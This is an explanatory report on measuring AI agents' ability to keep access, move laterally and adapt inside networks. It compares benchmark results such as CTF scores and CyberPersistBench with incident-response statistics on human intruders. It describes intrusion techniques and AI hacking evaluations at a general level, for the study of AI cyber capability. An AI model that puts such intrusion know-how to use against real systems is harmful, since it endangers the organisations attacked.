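# Benchmarking AI agent persistence against data on human intrusion campaigns

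## What is measured, and why short hacking challenges miss it

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools, in repeated steps, to pursue a goal. Researchers have tested for several years how well agents can attack computer systems, but most of their tests are short and end once the agent breaks into something. People who break into real organisations often stay for weeks, spread from one machine to the next and look for another way when something fails. Benchmarking the persistence of AI agents means measuring whether agents can do the same and comparing the results with investigators' records of human intruders.

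### One intrusion, from entry to detection

An intrusion campaign is a sustained operation against an organisation's network, lasting from first entry until the intruder reaches a goal or the defenders remove them. In September 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) published an unusually detailed account of a campaign against a large federal civilian agency.

The intruders got in on July 11, 2024, through a flaw in a public-facing server for map data. The flaw had been public for eleven days, and the agency had not patched it. This gave the intruders a foothold, meaning working access to at least one machine in the target network. They then worked to keep access, which means making a foothold survive restarts, password changes and clean-up. They planted malicious scripts on internet-facing servers, set up automatic scheduled tasks, and used valid accounts.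 They also opened a second channel, which CISA thinks was a backup, to their control server.

The intruders moved from the map server to a web server and then to a database server. Spreading from one compromised machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement. They were running scripts on the web server by July 14, so the breakout time (from first entry to first lateral movement) was three days or less. On July 24 they took over a second map server from outside, through the same flaw, and CISA counts that as a separate entry. They therefore reached only two of the four compromised machines by lateral movement, so counting compromised machines would overstate how well they spread.

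Some of what the intruders tried did not work. An early attempt to load an extra component on the first server probably failed, since the logs show that the server could not find the file. Near the end, they tried several tools already on the database server, one after another, to bring a file onto it. On July 31 the agency's endpoint detection software, which watches individual machines for suspicious activity, flagged the file, and the agency contained the intrusion the next day. The dwell time, the time between the start of an intrusion and its detection, was 20 days. It could have been four, because the same software had raised an alert on the first server on July 15 that nobody noticed. A long dwell time can therefore reflect inattentive defenders as much as a skilful intruder.

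Investigators describe campaigns like this one using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruder behaviour kept by the US non-profit MITRE. Its top level consists of tactics, which MITRE explains as the "why" of an action, such as getting into a network, stealing passwords or moving through the environment. Each tactic contains techniques, the ways of reaching that goal, and many techniques divide into sub-techniques. The current version for company networks, dated October 13, 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Labels change between versions. CISA mapped the 2024 intrusion to version 17, which still had a tactic named Defense Evasion. MITRE split that tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026) for that month.

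ATT&CK groups actions by the intruder's aim. Persistence and lateral movement are tactics in it, but recovering from failure is not, because a second attempt has the same aim as the first. Counting ATT&CK techniques therefore can't show how well an intruder adapts.

### Two senses of persistence, three abilities

In security writing, persistence means keeping access. MITRE's *Persistence* defines it as the techniques that preserve access "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". People who study AI agents often use the word to mean an agent's continued, purposeful work on a long task. That second sense is better called sustained effort, because either can easily occur without the other. A scheduled task planted in the first hour can give an intruder access while nobody is at the keyboard, and an agent can work for a whole day without gaining a foothold.

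Until recently, AI agents were poor at sustained effort. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this weakness with the security company Irregular. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, reports that many older models plateaued early. They lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches, so extra time mostly added cost. Models released from November 2025 onward kept making progress for much longer. Whether they use that capacity to stay inside a network is a separate question, which depends on three abilities: keeping access, moving laterally and adapting after failure. To measure any of these, an evaluator needs a result they can observe without relying on the agent's own account.

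*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether an agent can keep its access to a machine. The agent starts with restricted access to a machine that is already compromised and tries to make that access last. The evaluator then withdraws the original credentials and, depending on the task, restarts services, kills processes or reboots the machine, and checks whether the access remains. Fresh random values at each stage prevent an old log entry from being mistaken for new activity. The evaluator also traces whatever survived back to the operating system's own mechanisms, so a program merely left looping in the background gets no credit. A foothold that damages the machine's legitimate services gets no credit either.

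To show lateral movement, an agent must prove it has working access to another machine, for example with the output of a command that ran there. Finding the machine on the network or holding an untested password is not enough. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to its checkpoints, the observable intermediate results that show how far an attempt at a task got. A checkpoint counts only when the evidence appears in a command's output or a service's reply, not when the agent merely attempts the action. The CISA case suggests that the agent must also reach the new machine from inside the network.

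Adaptation is the hardest of the three to observe, because something has to go wrong first. In one of the tasks that Shao and colleagues built, the agent's preferred strategy becomes unavailable, and the evaluator records whether the agent abandons it for a workable fallback. In another, the agent gets an ambiguous result and may check it, carry on, switch strategy or stop. The evidence for adaptation is progress by a second route after the first has visibly closed. A run provides no evidence either way if the agent succeeds at the first try or never reaches the obstacle.

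Shao and colleagues use "exposure" to mean that the agent has reached the point in the task where it can first use the ability under test. The idea matters for all three abilities. In tests published in August 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed poor at remembering a piece of information and using it later, but in many of the failed runs it had never found the information. Similarly, if an evaluator asked an agent to break in and then keep access, every failed break-in would look like a failure to keep access. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the agent its foothold at the start.

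### What a capture-the-flag challenge measures

Most published scores for AI hacking come from a much simpler format, the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF). A CTF is a short, self-contained puzzle in which the player exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". A computer can mark the result unambiguously, and people compete in CTFs too, so AI results can be compared with human ones. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in one of the hardest competitions of 2025, where it came 25th, ahead of 93% of the human entrants.

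AISI sorts its CTF tasks into four difficulty levels. It says tasks at the top level, expert, typically require ten or more years of experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The Decoder reports that in the same tests it scored about 85% on the easier apprentice level and 95% on the beginner level.

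Those numbers were soon out of date. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's score changed by more than four points between two AISI reports, which is a reason not to read much into the gap between the models. Later in 2026 AISI gave a newer version of Mythos Preview the six longest tasks in its suite of short challenges, each of which it estimates would take a human expert at least eight hours. The model solved all six on every attempt, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on the length of the attempt.

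RAND, a US research institute, has produced the most striking evidence that CTFs have become too easy. In an earlier RAND study, people worked on a set of CTF challenges for eight hours with help from chatbots from August 2025. They struggled, had almost no success on the harder challenges, and gained no statistically significant benefit from the AI. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent program from Anthropic, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only to deal with hung processes.

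Sperisen and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that CTFs may be approaching saturation, the point at which leading models score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them. That wording now looks cautious. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the same complaint from Stanford University's AI Index and from a co-founder of the testing company Armadin, whose team had decided by late 2025 that the public cyber benchmarks were useless. Armadin has a commercial interest in saying so, but later scores support the claim. When Irregular tested a newer OpenAI model on 22 short challenges, the model solved 20 of them at least once (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Anthropic has also moved away from CTFs. For Claude Opus 5, it lists five cyber benchmarks and a set of outside tests on simulated networks, but no CTF suite.

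Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that scores on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to the maximum, which hid a large difference in how well the two models developed working exploits.

Harder puzzles would restore some of the spread between models, but they would not measure persistence. AISI notes that even expert-level CTFs test specific skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across several machines. Chen and colleagues point out that such tests treat a flag, a connection that will die at the next restart and a durable foothold as equal successes, although they take different abilities to achieve. Nobody reboots the machine after the agent finds the flag to check whether its access survives. An agent may hit a dead end and recover, but the score records only the flag. There is also usually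 no defender, so clumsy and noisy work is not penalized. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want future tests to include active defenders, though they admit that such tests are much more expensive and depend on how good the defenders are.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher on short hacking challenges than on tests of persistence. On Irregular's short challenges, it averaged 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues found that it could establish lasting access in 42.4% of their tasks, even with three tries at each. The two sets of tasks differ in difficulty and set-up, so the scores are not directly comparable, but nobody could have predicted the lower score from the higher ones. There is a similar hint in Irregular's own results, where GPT-6 Astra reached 100% in both of those categories but only 52% in evading detection,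 almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How the set-up changes the score

A score belongs to a model in a particular set-up, and three features of the set-up can move it a good deal.

The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. On a plain research scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 86 of 203 tasks, or 42.4%. With OpenAI's own Codex program as the scaffold, it solved 81, but Codex's safety policy blocked all three attempts on 22 of the tasks. Chen and colleagues left those 22 out, which gives a success rate of 44.8%, slightly higher than on the plain scaffold. Counting them as failures gives 39.9%, which is lower. Both calculations are defensible. The higher figure is closer to what the model can do when nothing blocks it, and the lower one is closer to what a Codex user would get.

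The budget is the limit on tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), steps or hours allowed for one attempt. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, at an average cost of around $10 per attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a score that is still rising when the tokens run out as a lower bound on the model's ability. The same study found that the tokens a task requires grow with the time it would take a skilled person, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. This bias is especially serious when measuring intrusion campaigns, which are among the longest tasks.

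Scores also depend on how repeated attempts are counted. Chen and colleagues report pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. A pass@3 of 42.4% is compatible with an average success rate per attempt anywhere from 14%, if the model solved each of those tasks only once, to 42%, if it solved them every time. On Irregular's longer attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra shows a similar gap between the two measures, succeeding in 59% of attempts on average and at least once on nine scenarios out of ten. Counting a task as solved after one success suits an attacker who can fail without consequences. In a live network, a failed attempt may raise the alarm, as the file transfers did in 2024, and then the success rate per attempt is the better guide.

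Repeated short attempts also can't replace a long one. One of AISI's simulated company networks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and AISI saw no model complete it on a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts at 10 million tokens each would all have failed, despite using more than three times that amount in total.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers can compare AI agents with human intruders using several kinds of evidence, each suited to different questions. Incident-response records like CISA's show how long intruders stayed and how fast they moved, but they cover only intrusions that somebody caught and are limited by the traces that remain. For example, CISA could not recover most of the files on one server and does not know how the intruders gained higher privileges. Counts of ATT&CK techniques show which methods investigators report most often. Test designs based on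 incident data address whether a test resembles what intruders do. Researchers need controlled tests to find out whether an agent has a given ability and how reliably it can use it. They can run these tests on single machines or in a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines for running attacks. Comparisons by time put agents and people on one scale, usually the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Reports of real intrusions by AI agents show what has already happened outside the laboratory, but nobody controlled the conditions or measured how much people helped.

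## Incident records of how long intruders stay and how fast they move

Most public figures on the pace of human intruders come from a few security companies that investigate break-ins for paying clients. Each company pools its cases once a year and publishes summary statistics. The best known is dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays in a network. An evaluator could ask whether an AI agent can last as long as human intruders typically do, but dwell time is a weak measure of skill because it also depends on how hard the defenders are looking, what the intruder wants and how far back the logs go. Measures of speed are somewhat better but have their own problems.

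### How investigators date an intrusion

Investigators usually arrive after someone has raised an alarm. The date of detection is easy to establish. To date the start of the intrusion, they work backwards through login records, network logs, file timestamps and old alerts, looking for the earliest trace they can tie to the intruder.

Unit 42, the response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports in its *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) that investigators used two or more sources of evidence in 87% of incidents, and as many as ten in complex ones. *Nowhere, man* (2026), from the security company Sophos, describes how its staff turn such evidence into statistics. They recorded each investigation in 52 standard fields, asked the lead investigator about anything unclear, and excluded the cases they still could not clarify. They kept 661 cases and used the timeline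 of each to date the entry, the theft of data and the detection. The published times therefore come from the better-documented intrusions, and intruders who destroy the logs are less likely to be represented.

Even complete logs can leave it unclear when an intrusion began. Intruders often log in with a stolen password, and Sophos points out that the password may have been stolen long before anyone used it. In 42% of its cases, investigators could tell that the intruder had working credentials but not how the intruder got them.

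Companies mostly report median dwell times because most intrusions last days or weeks but a few last years, and those few can pull the average far above the typical case. They barely affect the median, which is the middle value when the cases are sorted by length. But a median of two weeks would be the same whether the longest intrusion lasted a month or five years, so it doesn't show how long the longest intrusions last, and those are the ones in which keeping access is hardest.

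### Two weeks at the median, over a year in the tail

Mandiant, a Google-owned incident-response company, has published dwell times for well over a decade. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations into targeted attacks during 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. Espionage cases and North Korean IT worker cases each had a median of 122 days.

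The espionage and IT worker cases have little in common apart from their dwell time. The IT workers are North Korean operatives who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send their pay to the regime. Unit 42, which removed activity of this kind from more than 20 organisations, says some of them also use their access for espionage. Their dwell time measures how long a fraudulent employee goes unnoticed. Such an employee may never need a technical way to keep access after a password change, because the employer will supply the new password. Only the espionage figure is much use for judging the technical ability to keep access.

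The longest stays in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) involve BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden program that lets an intruder back in), and had an average dwell time of 393 days. According to the report, intruders put such programs on network appliances, which cannot run the usual security software, and the programs routinely survive reboots and standard clean-up. Unit 42 found BRICKSTORM in a year-long campaign against IT service providers, where it hid its control traffic inside ordinary encrypted web sessions.

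These cases come closest to what *CyberPersistBench* tests, since the intruder has to keep access while defenders try to remove it. But the intruders owed much of their success to choosing a device that nobody was monitoring, which an agent can't do if the evaluator picks its starting machine. The 393 days are also an average, so a few extremely long cases may account for much of the figure.

Dwell times have fallen sharply since 2015, when Mandiant's median was 146 days, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Hurley (2022), in *Dwell time dips down, but hasty hackers still have the upper hand*, reported that the median was down to 24 days by the start of this decade and to 21 for the fifteen months to December 2021. It was 16 days in 2022 and 10 in 2023, and it has crept up since.

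The fourteen-day median falls between two rather different groups of intruders and describes neither well. SecurityWeek reports that 43.3% of intrusions in 2023 lasted a week or less, while 22.3% fell in a band reaching up to six months and 6.0% in one reaching up to five years. SecurityWeek suggests that the short stays are mostly by ordinary criminals seeking a quick payout, and the long ones mostly by state-backed spies. Mandiant reports that in 2025 slightly fewer cases ended within a week and more lasted between a week and six months.

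### The 22-second hand-off

Criminals increasingly divide the work. One group breaks into many organisations using low-effort methods, such as malicious advertisements, and passes the access to a second group, which may steal data or deploy ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay). The median time between the first access and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Mandiant.

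Twenty-two seconds is too short for a person to transfer access, and usually nobody has to do it by hand. The first group used to advertise its access on underground forums and wait for a buyer. Now it often installs the second group's software as part of the original infection, and SecurityWeek notes that in many cases the process is automated. The 22 seconds end when the second group has access, which may be long before it does anything with it. An evaluator who compared an agent's speed with this figure would be comparing it with the speed of a software installation rather than that of a person.

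Some 30% of the ransomware cases that Kutscher describes began with an earlier compromise, twice the share in 2024. In such cases, the group that did the damage may never have broken in. Many criminals now begin in much the same position as an agent that is given its foothold at the start of a test, so such tests are less artificial than they can look.

### How fast intruders spread and steal

CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that monitors its customers' networks, found that breakout time in criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies that the average time fell by around 40%, from about 48 minutes. By comparison, the intruders in CISA's case took up to three days to reach a second machine.

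An intrusion that never spreads has no breakout time, so the average covers only intruders who reached a second machine. If an AI agent reaches a second machine in 29 minutes, but only in one attempt out of ten, it matches the human average for speed. We can't tell whether it is as reliable as human intruders, because nobody has counted how often they fail.

Breakout time also doesn't capture some of the fastest thefts. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes criminals who phone employees while posing as IT staff, take over their sign-on accounts and copy data from the company's cloud applications. One group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. These intruders don't need to move to a second machine, so they would score zero on a test of lateral movement.

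Unit 42 measures time to exfiltration from the first compromise to the confirmed theft of data from the network. The median was two days in its latest cases, and the fastest quarter took 72 minutes or less, compared with 285 minutes in 2024. Palo Alto Networks announced the findings in *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), under the headline "Attacks Now 4x Faster".

That headline makes a modest change look dramatic. The share of incidents that reached exfiltration within an hour rose only from 19% to 22%. If that share and the headline figure were calculated from the same cases, the fastest quarter in 2024 included another 6% of cases, the slowest of which took 285 minutes. In 2025 it included only another 3%, the slowest of which took 72 minutes. A shift of a few percentage points cut the headline figure by three quarters because so few intrusions fall in that time range.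 Half of all cases still took two days or more.

Sophos also measures the time to an intermediate step, the first attempt to get into Active Directory, which controls accounts and permissions in most company networks running Windows. The median was 3.4 hours after the intruder got in. A year earlier it was 11 hours, according to Sophos (2025), which noted that these attempts often succeed but not always. Data left the network about 79 hours after the start of the attack, and less than two hours before detection. This short gap suggests that the theft, or whatever the intruder did next, often led to the detection.

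The table sets the main results side by side.

| Source | Cases | What it timed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Targeted attacks investigated in 2025 | Compromise to detection | Median 14 days |
| Mandiant | Intrusions in 2025 with a hand-off between groups | First access to a second group having access | Median 22 seconds |
| CrowdStrike | Criminal intrusions in 2025 | First access to lateral movement | Average 29 minutes |
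| Unit 42 | More than 750 response cases, October 2024 to September 2025 | First compromise to confirmed data theft | Median 2 days |
| Sophos | 661 cases, November 2024 to October 2025 | Start of attack to detection | Median 3 days |
| Sophos | The same 661 cases, where the step could be dated | First access to first attempt on Active Directory | Median 3.4 hours |

All of these are elapsed times, which can include sleep, weekends and deliberate waiting, whereas the time horizon uses hours of human work. Sophos found that intruders launched 88% of ransomware outside the victim's business hours, when fewer people would notice. A criminal who is ready at noon and waits until midnight adds twelve hours to the record without doing any work.

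Mandiant's red teams, who attack organisations with their permission, need five to seven days on average to achieve their objectives, according to Google Cloud's summary of the findings for 2023. This figure avoids the problem of dating the start of an intrusion, because the teams know exactly when they began. The teams are skilled, but each client sets different objectives, so the average is only a rough guide to how long a capable human team takes.

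### What brings a dwell time to an end

Dwell time ends when the organisation learns of the intrusion. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the organisation found the intruder on its own in 52% of cases, an outsider such as the police alerted it in 34%, and the intruder announced the break-in in 14%. In ransomware cases, the intruder notified the victim 44% of the time, and the organisation found the intruder on its own 41% of the time.

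Extortionists have to reveal themselves to get paid, so a short dwell time can be a sign of success for them. SecurityWeek noted that the falling medians of earlier years partly reflected successful attacks. Google Cloud's figures for 2024 fit this pattern, with a median of 5 days when the intruder notified the victim, 10 when the organisation found the intrusion itself and 26 when another outside party reported it. An evaluator who ranked intruders by dwell time would therefore place a ransomware gang that achieved its goal in two days below a clumsy spy who went unnoticed for a month.

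Dwell time depends just as much on the defender, as the overlooked alert in CISA's case showed. Sophos customers whose networks it monitors around the clock had a median dwell time of two days, compared with five days for organisations that called in its incident-response team. Monitoring presumably explains much of that gap, though some of it may come from differences in the clients or in the attacks they face.

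This makes dwell time hard to apply to tests of AI agents. In a simulated network with no defender, an agent could stay until the evaluator switched the machines off, so the evaluator would determine its dwell time. With a defender, dwell time would depend on how good the defender was.

### Lost beginnings and missing cases

Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. An intruder who has been inside for 393 days got in about ten months before the oldest surviving entry, and Mandiant says that organisations in this position cannot identify how the intrusion began. Some intruders also clear logs and disguise changes to files. If investigators have to treat the oldest trace they find as the start, the recorded dwell time will be too short, and the error will be largest for the intruders who stay longest.

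Smaller organisations may keep logs for even less time. Sophos found that cases of logs missing because of short retention had doubled in a year, largely because of firewalls that kept records for only seven days by default, and sometimes for only 24 hours. Missing logs also affect the exfiltration times. Sophos confirmed data theft in 49.8% of its ransomware cases and suspected it in another 4%, which it usually couldn't confirm because firewall logs were missing.

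The 2025 dwell-time figures cover only intrusions that were discovered and investigated, whenever they began. A spy who got in during 2025 and is still there will enter the statistics only if someone finds them. The records are therefore weakest on the most persistent intruders, whom an evaluator would most like to compare with an agent.

### When the mix of cases changes

Median dwell time can change a lot when the mix of incidents changes, even if every type of intruder behaves exactly as before. Suppose a response firm handles nine incidents in a year, with dwell times of 2, 4, 6, 8, 11, 14, 20, 122 and 122 days. The median is 11 days. The next year, the firm gets two more espionage cases of 122 days and no longer has the two shortest cases, so the list becomes 6, 8, 11, 14, 20, 122, 122, 122 and 122. The median nearly doubles to 20 days, and the mean rises from 34 days to 61.

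Something similar probably happened to the real figures. Between 2024 and 2025, espionage groups grew from 8% to 16% of the groups that Mandiant observed, while financially motivated ones fell from 55% to 41%. Mandiant's report says the longer dwell times probably reflect the number of espionage and North Korean IT worker cases, which requires only a change in the mix of intruders. Kutscher, writing for the same company, says they probably reflect growing sophistication, especially in evading defences. Showing that intruders got better would require comparing similar cases, such as espionage cases in 2024 and 2025. Worse detection seems an unlikely cause, since the share of organisations that discovered the intrusion themselves rose from 43% to 52%.

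The median fell from 16 days to 10 in 2023. In a release carried by Medianet (2024), the company said the likely cause was ransomware, which had grown from 18% to 23% of cases. Internal detection had also risen, from 37% to 46%, and the company took the two trends together as a sign that defenders were improving. Both changes would shorten the median, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

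Sophos provides the clearest case of a sample changing the result. Its overall median dwell time fell from four days to two in 2024, largely because it had added the customers it monitors to the dataset, according to a Sophos release reprinted by The Iskandarian. The median for 2025 is three days, which Sophos calls a decrease although it is a day longer than the figure it published the year before. Dwell time did fall by 29% among organisations that called in its incident-response team, one of the two main components of the overall figure. Sophos also added cases that year from Secureworks, a company it had just bought.

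### Who calls in a response firm

None of these companies has a random sample of intrusions. Unit 42 says that in each of its cases the client's security staff had asked for outside help, so it does not see intrusions that organisations handled themselves. About 65% of the organisations in its cases have their headquarters in the United States. It also acknowledges a trend towards larger clients with more mature security, and an emphasis on cases that reveal emerging trends, which helps to warn defenders but does not help to estimate what is typical.

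Sophos's cases mostly come from different kinds of organisations than Mandiant's. About 84% are from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and just over half are from those with 250 or fewer. The gap between Sophos's three-day median dwell time and Mandiant's 14 days is therefore no evidence that either company's clients face more patient intruders. The clients may simply differ in the kinds of attack they face and in their level of monitoring.

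How a security company prices its services can affect its incident data. The number of attempts at business email compromise, in which criminals misuse a company's email accounts, quadrupled in a year in Sophos's records. Sophos suspects the main reason was a new service that lets clients hire its investigators by the hour, which made small investigations affordable.

### Whether the records still describe people

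A human baseline has to come from human intruders, but the companies disagree about how much AI had already changed the pace of intrusions in 2025. Unit 42 links the faster thefts to AI and says attackers moved from experimenting with it to using it routinely. Its evidence from actual cases is mostly circumstantial, such as attack scripts with unusually thorough comments. It also cites its own simulation of an AI-assisted attack, which reached exfiltration in 25 minutes. Sophos verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker in its cases for the year, a deepfake video that the target reported before any harm was done. Mandiant likewise does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches.

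Investigators would miss much of what AI did because attackers mostly use it on their own machines, as Unit 42 admits. But none of the companies shows that AI caused the change in speed, and at least some of it has ordinary explanations, such as the pre-installed software behind the 22-second hand-offs. The 2025 figures are probably still a fair record of people working with conventional tools and scripts.

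Later figures may not describe human intruders alone. CrowdStrike's threat-hunting reports used to cover only intrusions in which a person was working by hand inside the network, but the latest one, which runs to June 2026, also includes automated attacks. It counted about 4% more intrusions than the year before, after a rise of 27% in the previous report, but the two growth rates are not comparable because the scope changed. Anyone who wants to know how people alone perform will increasingly have to use older records or separate the hand-operated intrusions from the rest.

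## Counts of the techniques intruders use

Dwell time and breakout time describe only the pace of an intrusion. The main public evidence of what intruders did is counts of ATT&CK techniques. Test designers can use these counts to check whether AI agents face the same kinds of work as human intruders. The best-known rankings of techniques disagree a good deal, largely because their publishers count different things.

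### How an action becomes a percentage

*A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) explains how its compilers hand-labelled descriptions of intruders' actions in investigators' reports. They first identified the tactic. If an intruder set a program to run every time a machine started up, for example, the tactic would be persistence. They then chose the most specific technique or sub-technique that the report supported, using the broader technique when there was too little evidence for a sub-technique.

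Companies that monitor many networks do much of the labelling in advance. The security company Red Canary writes detection rules for particular techniques and links them to ATT&CK where possible, according to its *Methodology* (2026). In 2025 its system generated 419 million leads and narrowed them to 8.5 million potentially malicious events, of which 110,000 were real threats. Red Canary counts a rule's technique when the rule has helped uncover a real threat, so the count omits actions that trigger neither a rule nor an alert.

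Publishers finish by dividing their counts by a total, but they choose different totals. *Multi-Source Analysis of Top ATT&CK Techniques* (2023), by the research firm Cyentia, compared 22 public sources of technique statistics. Eleven gave percentages, but some were percentages of cases, some of detections and some of all the techniques observed. One source put data encryption at 100% because it covered only ransomware. Cyentia decided the percentages were not comparable and used ranks instead.

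In the version of ATT&CK that Cyentia used, 25 of the 193 techniques belonged to more than one tactic. The "valid accounts" technique, which means using genuine login details, belonged to four, including initial access and persistence. Most sources record only the technique, so adding up their figures by tactic may count the same login four times.

### What the main rankings count

For each technique, the full M-Trends report that Kutscher introduced gives the percentage of 2025 intrusions in which Mandiant's investigators saw it. The percentages fit a total of 412 intrusions, of which the smallest, 0.2%, would be one intrusion and the largest, 45.9%, would be 189.

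The most common persistence technique was external remote services, such as company VPNs, at 23.8%, followed by account manipulation at 18.7% and valid accounts at 17.0%. But external remote services and valid accounts are also ways of getting in, and Mandiant prints the same figures for them under initial access, so the table can't show how many intruders used them to come back. Account manipulation, which includes adding an account to a more powerful group or registering a new device, is the most common persistence technique that isn't also an entry route. The most common lateral movement technique was remote services, at 30.6%. This means logging in to another machine through ordinary features such as remote desktop. The next most common was using stolen access tokens and similar substitutes for a password, at 6.3%.

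Red Canary's *2026 Threat Detection Report* (2026) ranks techniques using about 34,000 higher-severity threats from 2025, out of the 110,000 the company detected across 1,700 organisations. Cloud accounts, a form of valid accounts, came first, and no lateral movement technique made the top ten. Red Canary tries to stop intruders early, and it says that its data lean towards the early stages of an intrusion, while incident responders see more of the middle and end. The fourth-ranked technique, taking data from cloud storage, appeared in 659 threats, or about 2%, whereas Mandiant's fourth-ranked technique appeared in 30.6% of intrusions. An intruder whom Red Canary stops within minutes has had little time to use many techniques.

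The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre run by MITRE, pools "sightings", security events that companies have mapped to ATT&CK. Its *Key Results* cover more than 1.6 million sightings from August 2021 to September 2023. None of the top fifteen techniques was a persistence technique. Remote services ranked tenth and removable media, such as infected USB sticks, ranked twelfth. These data are now three years old. The Center planned renewed work in 2026 on prioritising techniques, according to its *2025 Impact Report*.

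Picus Security's *Picus Red Report* (2026) ranks attack techniques by counting what malicious files do. The company says the ranking shows the techniques attackers use most to maintain access and avoid detection. The report covers 1.1 million files and 15.5 million actions, about 14 per file. Process injection ranks first, and automatic start at boot or login ranks seventh. No lateral movement technique is in the top ten.

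| Source | Unit and sample | Highest for keeping access | Highest for lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Intrusions in 2025, apparently 412 | External remote services (23.8%) | Remote services (30.6%) |
| Red Canary | About 34,000 higher-severity threats in 2025 | Cloud accounts (1st overall) | None in top 10 |
| Center for Threat-Informed Defense | 1.6 million sightings, 2021–2023 | None in top 15 | Remote services (10th overall) |
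| Picus | 1.1 million malicious files | Automatic start at boot or login (7th overall) | None in top 10 |

CISA also has data from assessments in which its staff break into organisations that have asked for a test. The testers know exactly what they tried, including what failed, whereas investigators have to reconstruct what intruders tried. But the counts describe the habits of CISA's testers, who may not attack the way criminals or spies do.

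### Why process injection ranks first and nearly last

Process injection means hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program that is already running. Picus ranks it first and the Center ranks it eighth, but Mandiant saw it in only 1.0% of intrusions, about four cases.

The choice of what to count probably explains most of this. Process injection is done by malware, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses the tools already on the machine may need little malware. Suppose nine out of ten intrusions involve only stolen passwords. In the tenth, the intruder uses a program that injects its code into other processes, and criminals have released 500 slightly different copies of that program. An investigator would find process injection in 10% of the intrusions, while an analyst who collects malicious files would find it in all 500 samples.

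Differences in what analysts and investigators can observe may widen the gap. An analyst can run a file in a closed environment and record what it does, but an investigator who arrives two weeks after an intrusion may find no trace of code that existed only in memory.

The counts also differ for removable media, which rank twelfth among the Center's sightings but appeared in only 0.5% of the intrusions Mandiant saw, apparently two. Malware that copies itself to every USB stick can set off an alert on each machine it reaches, and each alert can become a sighting. Mandiant counts intrusions, the unit closest to a campaign, so where the rankings conflict, its figures are the better guide to what an intruder does over a whole operation.

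### Techniques that go together

A ranking of single techniques doesn't show how intruders combine them. In *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Rahman and Williams (2022) looked for combinations in ATT&CK's technique lists for 115 groups of intruders and 484 malware families. For each pair of techniques, they calculated the support, which is the share of the 599 lists that contain both, and the confidence, which is the share of lists containing the first technique that also contain the second.

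The most common pair was running commands through a built-in interpreter and copying tools onto the victim's machine, and 40% of the lists contained both. That is only a little more than the roughly 35% expected if the two techniques were unrelated (0.62 × 0.56), since the first appeared in 62% of the lists and the second in 56%.

Phishing and user execution, in which someone opens a malicious file or link, are much more closely associated. They appear together in 17% of lists, compared with about 4% expected by chance, and 95% of the lists with phishing also include user execution. But this is close to true by definition, since a phishing email usually works only if someone opens a file or link.

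About 53% of the lists included a persistence technique, most often automatic start at boot or login, and only 16% included a lateral movement technique. Four fifths of the lists describe malware, so the second figure probably understates how often people move through a network by hand. The persistence figure may also be too low because Rahman and Williams classified scheduled tasks under execution.

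A larger problem is that each group's list combines everything public reports have said about it, sometimes over many years, so two techniques on the same list may never have occurred in the same network.

Single events avoid that problem, but each is too brief to show much of a campaign. In the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Technique Co-Occurrences*, about 19% of events contained more than one technique. The most common combination, found in over 140,000 events, was a Windows scripting tool, disguised code and the transfer of tools.

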